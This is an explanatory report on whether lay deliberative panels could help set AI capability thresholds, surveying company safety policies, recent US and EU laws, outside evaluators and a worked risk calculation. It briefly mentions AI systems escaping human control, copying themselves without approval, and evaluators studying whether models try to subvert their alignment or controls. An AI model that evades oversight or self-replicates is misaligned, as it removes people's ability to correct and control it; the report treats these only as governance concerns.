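# Can lay citizen deliberation set technical capability thresholds for AI?

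## What are capability thresholds and lay deliberative panels?

A capability threshold is a described level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop an activity, such as training the model further or releasing it. Current thresholds apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They address large-scale harms from biological and chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first corporate policy on such thresholds in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the same idea.

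A lay panel is a group of non-specialists who learn about an issue, deliberate on it and give a judgment. The body that pays for the panel, its commissioner, sets the question and receives the result. Many organisers choose members by sortition, a lottery adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Panels have considered electoral systems, gene technology in food, hospital sites and nuclear reactors. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit that promotes such panels, gives a total of 733 panels up to October 2023. Whether a panel could help set a capability threshold for AI depends on the type of threshold, how the panel works and which of several jobs "set" refers to.

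### Capability thresholds and their neighbours

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background. Someone with such a degree who tried to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen without help would probably fail at one of many practical steps. A model that could explain each step and diagnose each failure would raise the odds of success, an increase researchers call uplift. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on which trusted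 users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model.

The same policy has a higher threshold for novel weapons. To reach it, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. One hazard can therefore have several thresholds, which differ in whom the model helps and how much. Thresholds can also require different responses. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

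A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone is prepared to accept. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds is of this kind, because neither states a probability of harm. American aviation has a risk threshold, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives that example and sketches an AI equivalent, in which a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Unlike a capability, which is a property of the model alone, risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. The same model could therefore be above a capability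 threshold in two countries but exceed a risk threshold in only one. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, but consider risk estimates for AI so unreliable that they advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly as a guide in choosing capability thresholds.

The training-compute threshold, a specified number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the furthest from the harm itself. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. An American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Developers can forecast and measure compute before there is a finished model to test. But two models trained with equal compute may differ a good deal in what they can do, so Koessler and colleagues treat compute as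 a first filter for selecting models to study more closely, and capability as the trigger for action.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that someone has ruled unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. The scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Under Anthropic's approach, the company may release a model that could help a novice towards a biological weapon if its protections are good enough, whereas a red line on that ability would rule out release.

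People in the field do not use these terms consistently. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as a capability together with the safeguards adequate to it, and note that others mean the capability alone. In 2023, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues would call capability thresholds. This inconsistency matters for a lay panel because members who hear "red line" and think "never" would probably give different advice from members who hear "threshold" and think "only with precautions".

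### Four kinds of lay panel

In the two-stage lottery common in Australia and Canada, organisers send 10,000 to 20,000 invitations, often by post, to people chosen at random. They then draw the panel from those who accept, so that its mix of age, gender, place and income or education matches the population's. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* compared 289 cases for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and found the same phases in every format: members learn, then deliberate, then produce a result. The formats differ in scale and in the kind of result they produce.

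The smallest of the four is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology, a body with close links to the Danish parliament, developed in 1987. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods, the Board invites about 2,000 people at random. Those interested write a letter about themselves and their motives, and the Board selects 14 of them for the panel. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes the next steps. A planning committee of six to eight specialists oversees the balance of disciplines and approves an introductory text, often written by a science journalist. The citizens meet before the conference (for two weekends according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, for one according to Česnulaitytė), draft their questions and choose experts from the committee's suggestions.

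At the conference, the experts answer those questions in public and the citizens probe the answers. The panel then withdraws with a facilitator to write its report, which often takes until the early hours, according to *Consensus Conferences*. The members look for recommendations they can all accept instead of deciding by majority vote. On the last day they present the report to experts and politicians, with the press in attendance. In 1999, fourteen Australians used the format to study gene technology in food. They recommended a new office to oversee labelling and a licence fee for companies that sell genetically modified foods.

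A citizens' jury resembles a trial jury in its size and its reliance on witnesses. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed it in the United States in 1971. In their version, the organisers select 15 to 24 people at random, balancing the group for age, education, race, place and political affiliation, and the jury meets for three to six days. The Jefferson Center pays jurors a stipend to make it easier for all sorts of people to take part. Some witnesses give background and others argue openly for a position. Staff teach the jurors to spot bias and ask hard questions, and moderators keep any one juror from dominating. The jurors rate the staff's fairness each day, and on the final day they produce recommendations in their own words. Later Canadian and Australian juries tend to have 36 to 45 members and to meet over several weekends, because their designers thought people need the time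 in between to learn.

A citizens' assembly does much the same at greater length. The first met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider a new electoral system. An independent group of researchers often prepares the evidence. The members then hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and can commonly ask for more information or other witnesses. The wider public may also send in submissions. Trained facilitators lead the members through the options and trade-offs. The members vote on the recommendations, usually by majority, and often add a minority report if they still disagree. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 members and considered five subjects, including abortion, ageing and climate change.

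The deliberative poll instead measures how opinion changes when people learn more. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that researchers first survey a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend event and send them balanced briefing material. At the event, researchers randomly assign participants to small groups with trained moderators. The groups work out questions and put them to competing experts and politicians, and at the end everyone answers the original survey again. Participants don't have to reach agreement or write a joint report. In a South Korean poll in 2011, the share who thought their country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Fishkin's centre treats such shifts as the conclusions the whole public would reach given the same chance to learn. That holds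 only if the briefing was balanced and the participants resemble the people who did not attend.

Česnulaitytė's averages, from data up to 2020, give a sense of scale.

| Format | Members | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Cases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | 19 | Joint report by consensus |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | 115 | Joint recommendations |
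| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | 6 | Detailed recommendations, usually by vote |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Consecutive days | 14 | Survey results before and after |

The assembly figures rest on only six cases. Česnulaitytė also counted only processes commissioned by public authorities, which excludes most deliberative polls. Stanford counts more than 150 of those polls worldwide. A process's name doesn't reliably indicate its type either, since she classifies some British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because of their design.

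The number of participants limits what each format can show. If a random sample of 226 people splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. For 16 people it is about 25 points, so a consensus conference cannot estimate how much risk the public would accept from AI. Its participants can, however, come up with reasons and wording that no pollster thought to offer, whereas a deliberative poll yields answers only to the questions its designers wrote in advance.

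### What it means to "set" a threshold

Setting a threshold may mean any of four jobs: choosing the value it must serve, writing it, judging whether a model has crossed it, or reviewing the people who made that judgment. A lay panel might do one of these well and another badly. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes between shared values, the design of safety standards, and rules for particular local uses, and sees a place for the public at every level.

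In 2024 Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts on who should set thresholds and who should verify whether a system exceeds them, using a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents favoured panels of stakeholders such as governments, companies, academics and affected people for setting thresholds (1.08), and accredited third parties for verification (1.28). They supported public input into thresholds less (0.66) than input from academic and research institutions (1.43), and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute much. The survey did not cover sortition, and a stakeholder panel differs from a lay panel because many of its members represent organisations with positions to defend.

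Choosing the value means deciding how much danger to accept, and for what benefit. For instance, someone must decide whether a model that speeds up medical research justifies a small rise in the chance of a biological attack. In another chapter of the OECD study, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce guidance from the Kettering Foundation, an American research organisation, which recommends public deliberation when a community has to choose and there is no clear right answer. Of the four jobs, choosing the value fits that description best.

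Whoever writes the threshold has to turn that choice into words that testers can apply, and small differences in wording can change the threshold a lot. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes shows that in April the company clarified its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it had described in terms of doubling the rate of progress. Readers could take this to mean that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and Anthropic specified that it meant the former. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to bring it closer to the threat it had in mind. A panel could tell the drafters what to aim at and could object to a draft, but catching an ambiguity like the one in April probably takes some knowledge of how companies develop AI.

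The next step is to judge whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, which can be a close call. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The Kettering guidance advises against public deliberation on an issue that is solely technical, needs only a yes or no, or requires an immediate response. OpenAI's decision nearly fits all three descriptions. Anthropic's admission is a reason to doubt that such decisions are solely technical, because when tests leave doubt, someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

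Reviewing how a judgment was made arguably takes less technical knowledge than making it. A reviewer asks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether anyone with a stake in the release made the final decision. Conflicts of interest were among the strongest concerns in Schuett and colleagues' survey (1.54). Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, has had the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. Trial juries do a comparable job when they weigh expert testimony they could not have produced themselves. But juries see the evidence, whereas Anthropic removes sensitive details from the risk reports it publishes, so a lay panel reviewing them would need either access to those details or an account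 of them from someone it had reason to trust.

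## Who sets AI capability thresholds today?

AI companies set the capability thresholds for their own models. The European Union, California and New York have begun to regulate safety frameworks, the documents in which companies state their thresholds, tests and safeguards, but they let each company choose its own threshold levels. Since September 2026, several companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators examine how a company builds and tests its models but have no vote on its thresholds.

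### Inside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to the framework. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead with a model. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust if their case relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

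Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research involves some fine judgments. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities improve at twice their earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. This wording left unclear whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall rate stayed flat. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Someone more worried about research that already depends on AI could reasonably have decided the other way.

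Anthropic has loosened its commitments as well as clarified them. In October 2024, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It reasoned that the abilities it had described did not call for those safeguards. It made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

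Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. The argument may well be right, but it is partly about how much danger the public should bear because companies are competing, and a company board settled that question.

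OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, oversees it and recommends safeguards. OpenAI published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. This framework sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Several executives, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose changes to it, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight" to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The framework names no body outside management that must approve a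 new threshold. OpenAI may consult outside experts and "other stakeholders", but does not promise to.

Much therefore depends on how actively the non-profit uses its position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the non-profit kept total control only in the narrow area of safety decisions, and sees early warning signs that its oversight falls short. Outsiders have also had trouble establishing who carries out the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this.

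Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording is closer to a risk threshold than that of the other two companies, because applying it requires estimating harm and deciding what counts as severe. Governance bodies inside Google review the company's response.

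Companies also choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the framework and said the company would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

### What the law requires

Governments first asked companies to set thresholds voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. They were to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company could comply by explaining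 that the public takes no part.

A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which is binding, by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin for the uncertainty in its own assessments (Apollo Research, 2026). The Code does not specify the tiers or the size of the margin.

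The EU got OpenAI to address harmful manipulation, but there is still no threshold for it. The Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess, so OpenAI included it in its legal framework, a year after dropping persuasion from its own policy. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it, whereas it gives three for cyberattacks and three for weapons.

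California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that includes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The legislature set the severity of harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in its framework. The legislature left each company to decide how probable such an incident may be and which abilities would make it too probable.

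A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The penalty gives the thresholds some legal force, but it also exposes a company with a strict threshold to more legal risk than a company with a lax one.

New York nearly set a legal limit on risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit was vague, but courts or regulators could have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires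 large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

In all three jurisdictions, members of the public can read what companies publish but have no formal part in choosing a threshold. The EU came closest to involving them when thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with comments from more than a thousand participants, though these were mostly companies, academics and organised interest groups. The Code also lists surveys and community consultations among the ways a company may gather evidence about a risk. OpenAI's list of sources includes literature reviews, market analyses and consultation with experts, but no consultation of the public. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions, which determine which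 companies it covers. The department must take into account the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. A legislature could give a lay panel's result legal force, but none of these laws does so.

### What experts think of the arrangement

Few specialists favour leaving thresholds to the companies alone. Schuett and colleagues asked for views on 98 statements, and "thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" received the lowest score, −1.43 on the scale from −2 to 2. Having companies set thresholds for now and hand over to governments later scored −1.03. Respondents were also mildly opposed to thresholds set solely by governments, which scored −0.42. The score of 1.08 for stakeholder panels suggests that they wanted several parties to share the job.

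Of nine proposed ways to justify a threshold, respondents gave the least support to basing risk thresholds on people's preferences. They gave the most to basing capability thresholds on risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. These answers are consistent with respondents seeing thresholds mainly as a technical problem that experts outside the companies should handle, because the companies have a conflict of interest.

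The sample makes that view more likely. Schuett and colleagues invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. The results are good evidence that experts distrust company control, but weaker evidence about who should replace it, because respondents were asked about the influence of people like themselves. Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on some points that affect company control. For example, they gave 0.5 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while the others gave 1.33.

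The researchers also ran an open consultation on the OECD's AI website between July and October 2024. Forty-five participants answered six written questions. Twelve of them stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. The consultation was not a deliberation, because participants chose themselves and nobody briefed them or brought them together to discuss the issue. The organisers announced it through a blog post, email and LinkedIn. Many participants were probably specialists, since between them they recommended 79 publications, most often the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung.

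### Pacing and outside evaluators

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of frontier AI companies called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, with embedded evaluators as the first step. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all made statements supporting the idea. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

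Until recently, evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks could arise then. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal. As an example, Apollo cites a security incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says tests of the final model could not have caught it because it arose much earlier in development.

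The companies have begun to carry out their promises, though on different terms. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Their access has set limits, which Apollo may describe publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators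 the same access as an employee.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to keep such work honest. Its signatories want companies to use several evaluators, who should have no other significant business with the company, keep full editorial control over what they publish, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are meant to keep companies from influencing the findings, but they do not cover who decides how much danger evaluators must find before a company has to act.

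Even an evaluator with perfect access and complete independence would be judging a model against limits the company wrote. Apollo, for instance, proposes to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. If a company claims that its model is below a certain threshold, the evaluator can show that it isn't, but the company still chose the threshold.

The objection is weaker against evaluators who may comment more widely. Anthropic asks the external reviewers of its risk reports to say where they disagree with the key claims and to recommend ways to reduce risk, and it expects them to comment on the overall level of risk. A reviewer who thought a threshold too permissive could therefore say so publicly, and the company might find that hard to ignore. But the company would still make the decision, and the reviewer would be giving an expert's opinion on how much danger is acceptable to everyone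 else.

### The case for company and expert control

There are good reasons for the present arrangement. The companies have the models and most of the evidence about them, and they cannot safely share all of it. Some of it could help malicious actors, as Anthropic explains, and some is commercially sensitive. Even among its own employees, Anthropic guarantees the fully unredacted risk reports only to a group of at least 200.

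Speed is another reason. The best evidence is from August 2026, when a citizens' assembly that met once a month would have missed most of OpenAI's response to Astra, a model it suspected of Critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, and the company then extended its monitoring of the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

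The subject is also difficult. Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of progress is easy to misread. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of normal progress is then nine times nine, so a company would need an 81-fold gain in one year to double the rate, whereas many people would guess eighteenfold. Specialists also know how tests can mislead. A panel that took a low score as proof of safety would set its limits badly, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. For this reason, OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

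These reasons apply differently to each part of setting a threshold. Secrecy and speed matter most in judging whether a particular model has crossed one. OpenAI had to decide about Astra overnight, but it used a definition of Critical that it had written sixteen months earlier, in April 2025, which would have been enough time for an assembly. Speed also matters somewhat in drafting, since Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026 as readers and staff found problems with it. Technical knowledge matters for wording a threshold and judging what a model can do, but it gives specialists no special authority on how many deaths to risk for a faster cure. The people who know a model best also often work for the company that wants to sell it.

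OpenAI's leaders have said that the public should make some of these choices. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they called for people everywhere to "democratically decide" the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

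Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not propose a level for that limit or say who would check that companies kept to it. It wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. How society would decide this remains open, though some people have proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI.

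## Which parts of a threshold are technical and which are value judgments?

A capability threshold combines estimates about the world with decisions about how much danger to accept. Koessler and colleagues describe how a company or regulator could derive one by first choosing an acceptable level of risk. Analysts then build a risk model and estimate how likely each step towards harm is. They use the model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That capability becomes the threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide which new requirements power plants need.

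AI companies have seldom worked through the whole chain. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that capability thresholds still often neglect outside factors, such as who might want to attack. Every threshold lets some risk through, so a company that sets one has chosen to tolerate some risk even if it never states how much.

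### The steps from an acceptable risk to a threshold

Every step in the derivation has a factual part and a value part, though the proportions differ a good deal.

| Step | Factual part | Value part |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which harms count | What harm AI could plausibly cause | Which harms matter enough to limit |
| Choose an acceptable risk | What benefits a model brings | How much risk those benefits justify |
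| Build a risk model | How many people would try, and how often they would succeed | How cautious to be where evidence is thin |
| Find the capability that passes the limit | How far each ability raises the chance of success | How large a safety margin to leave |
| Attach safeguards | How far each safeguard lowers the risk, and what it costs | How much cost and inconvenience to impose, and on whom |

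Deciding which harms count can change what a limit means without changing the number. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If a lay panel accepted 30 in a million for "AI risk" without knowing whether the figure covered one hazard or three, its answer could be out by a factor of three. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.

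Developers also have to choose a baseline for measuring increases in risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that some compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models. If each new model may add 1 in 1,000 to the risk that existed just before its release, five models could raise the risk by 5 in 1,000 while each stays within its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes the risk from competitors' expected models, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The choice of baseline determines whether anyone has to answer for the accumulated risk, so it is more than a technical detail.

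Values matter most in choosing the acceptable risk. This involves deciding how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, or copied limits from elsewhere, and a few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. The resulting limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British commission accepts a chance of one in a million a year in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss federal office accepts one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Differences in what the limits cover may explain some of this 100,000-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

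The Dutch nuclear industry's limit contains an easily missed value judgment that one large disaster is worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total. The limit allows an accident that kills 1,000 people to be only one ten-thousandth as likely as one that kills ten. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would have chosen one hundredth, because the death toll is 100 times higher. Reasonable people disagree about that judgment, and no experiment could settle it.

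Values also affect the choice of safeguards. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators must keep reducing a risk in the middle range until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Engineers can estimate the cost and the benefit, but deciding what counts as grossly disproportionate is a value judgment.

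Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The harm from a frontier model would fall largely on people who didn't build it and don't profit from it, and a company has an incentive to discount harm to others. They still prefer a risk threshold defined by a company to none at all, and they say that society needs to discuss what level of risk it will accept. Their argument favors regulators over companies, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should decide alone or first ask a lay panel. They do mention public consultation as one way to include the public.

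### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that society tolerates an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a particular disaster, and that people try to cause it 20 times a year. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the yearly risk is roughly 20 times that chance. A model may therefore raise the chance of success per attempt by no more than about 0.001/20, or 1 in 20,000.

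The next task is to find the capability that would cause such a rise. Suppose an attempt has five stages and an unaided novice has a 10% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. A model that doubles the novice's chance at two stages makes overall success four times as likely, a rise of 0.00003, which is within the limit. A model that doubles it at three stages makes success eight times as likely, a rise of 0.00007, which is over the limit. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double a novice's chance at three of the five stages.

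Changing either of the first two figures moves the threshold.

| Added risk tolerated per year | Attempts per year | Allowed rise per attempt | A model crosses the threshold if it doubles the chance at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.00005 | Three stages |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.000005 | One stage |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.0005 | No number of stages |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.000005 | One stage |

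Making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts the allowed rise tenfold. If experts can say only that there are between 2 and 200 attempts a year, the allowed rise is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. With 2 attempts a year, a model could double a novice's chance at every stage without crossing the threshold, but with 200, it would cross by helping with one stage.

A lay panel's choice of tolerance matters even when expert uncertainty is large, because the two multiply. Whatever number of attempts the experts settle on, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the limit ten times stricter. Panels could also differ by much more than a factor of ten, as the British and Swiss limits do. But a panel would gain little from spending a day on whether to accept 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,500 when the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 100, as in this example. Placing the tolerance within a factor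 of ten is about as precise as the rest of the calculation warrants, though whether ordinary people can do that is an empirical question.

Someone also has to decide how to handle uncertainty about the number of attempts. If analysts assume 20 attempts and there are really 200, a model just within the limit adds a risk of 1 in 100 a year, ten times what society agreed to. If there are really 2, it adds only 1 in 10,000, and the company may have withheld a useful model for little reason. If the experts consider 2, 20 and 200 equally likely, the average is 74, and the allowed rise falls to about 0.0000135, nearly four times stricter than with the middle estimate. Someone who cares only about the overall probability of disaster would naturally use the average, while a more cautious person might plan for 200. A lay panel could reasonably have a view on this choice, which may matter as much as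 the tolerance.

The calculation depends on other assumptions that a panel would probably not notice unless someone pointed them out. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, but more people might try if a model could help them. Another 100 attempts a year at the unaided success rate would use up the whole tolerance, even if the model made none of them more likely to succeed. The way the result is described can also mislead. At the limit, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 5,000 to 6 in 5,000, which can be described as an increase of 1 in 1,000 or as a sixfold increase. Koessler and colleagues recommend the absolute figure, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

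Analysts can also work backwards from an existing threshold to the risk tolerance it implies. In the example, a company that restricts models only when they help at three stages is willing to release one that helps at two. With 20 attempts a year, releasing that model adds 20 × 0.00003, or about 1 in 1,700, to the yearly risk. A panel might find it easier to judge whether that is too much than to propose its own figure.

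### Questions that science cannot settle

More research would narrow some of these uncertainties, but others may be permanent. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-science" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose American standards then allowed, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. To check this directly with 95% confidence, researchers would have needed about eight billion mice. Measuring the rate of catastrophic reactor accidents would have meant building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

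A rise in success of 1 in 20,000 is just as hard to measure. Even if unaided novices never succeeded, researchers would have to watch about 60,000 attempts with the model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In practice they test the stages separately and multiply the results, as nuclear engineers did with the failure rates of reactor components. Weinberg distrusted such calculations because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. AI risk models have the same weakness, and a second one because they also have to predict what determined people will do.

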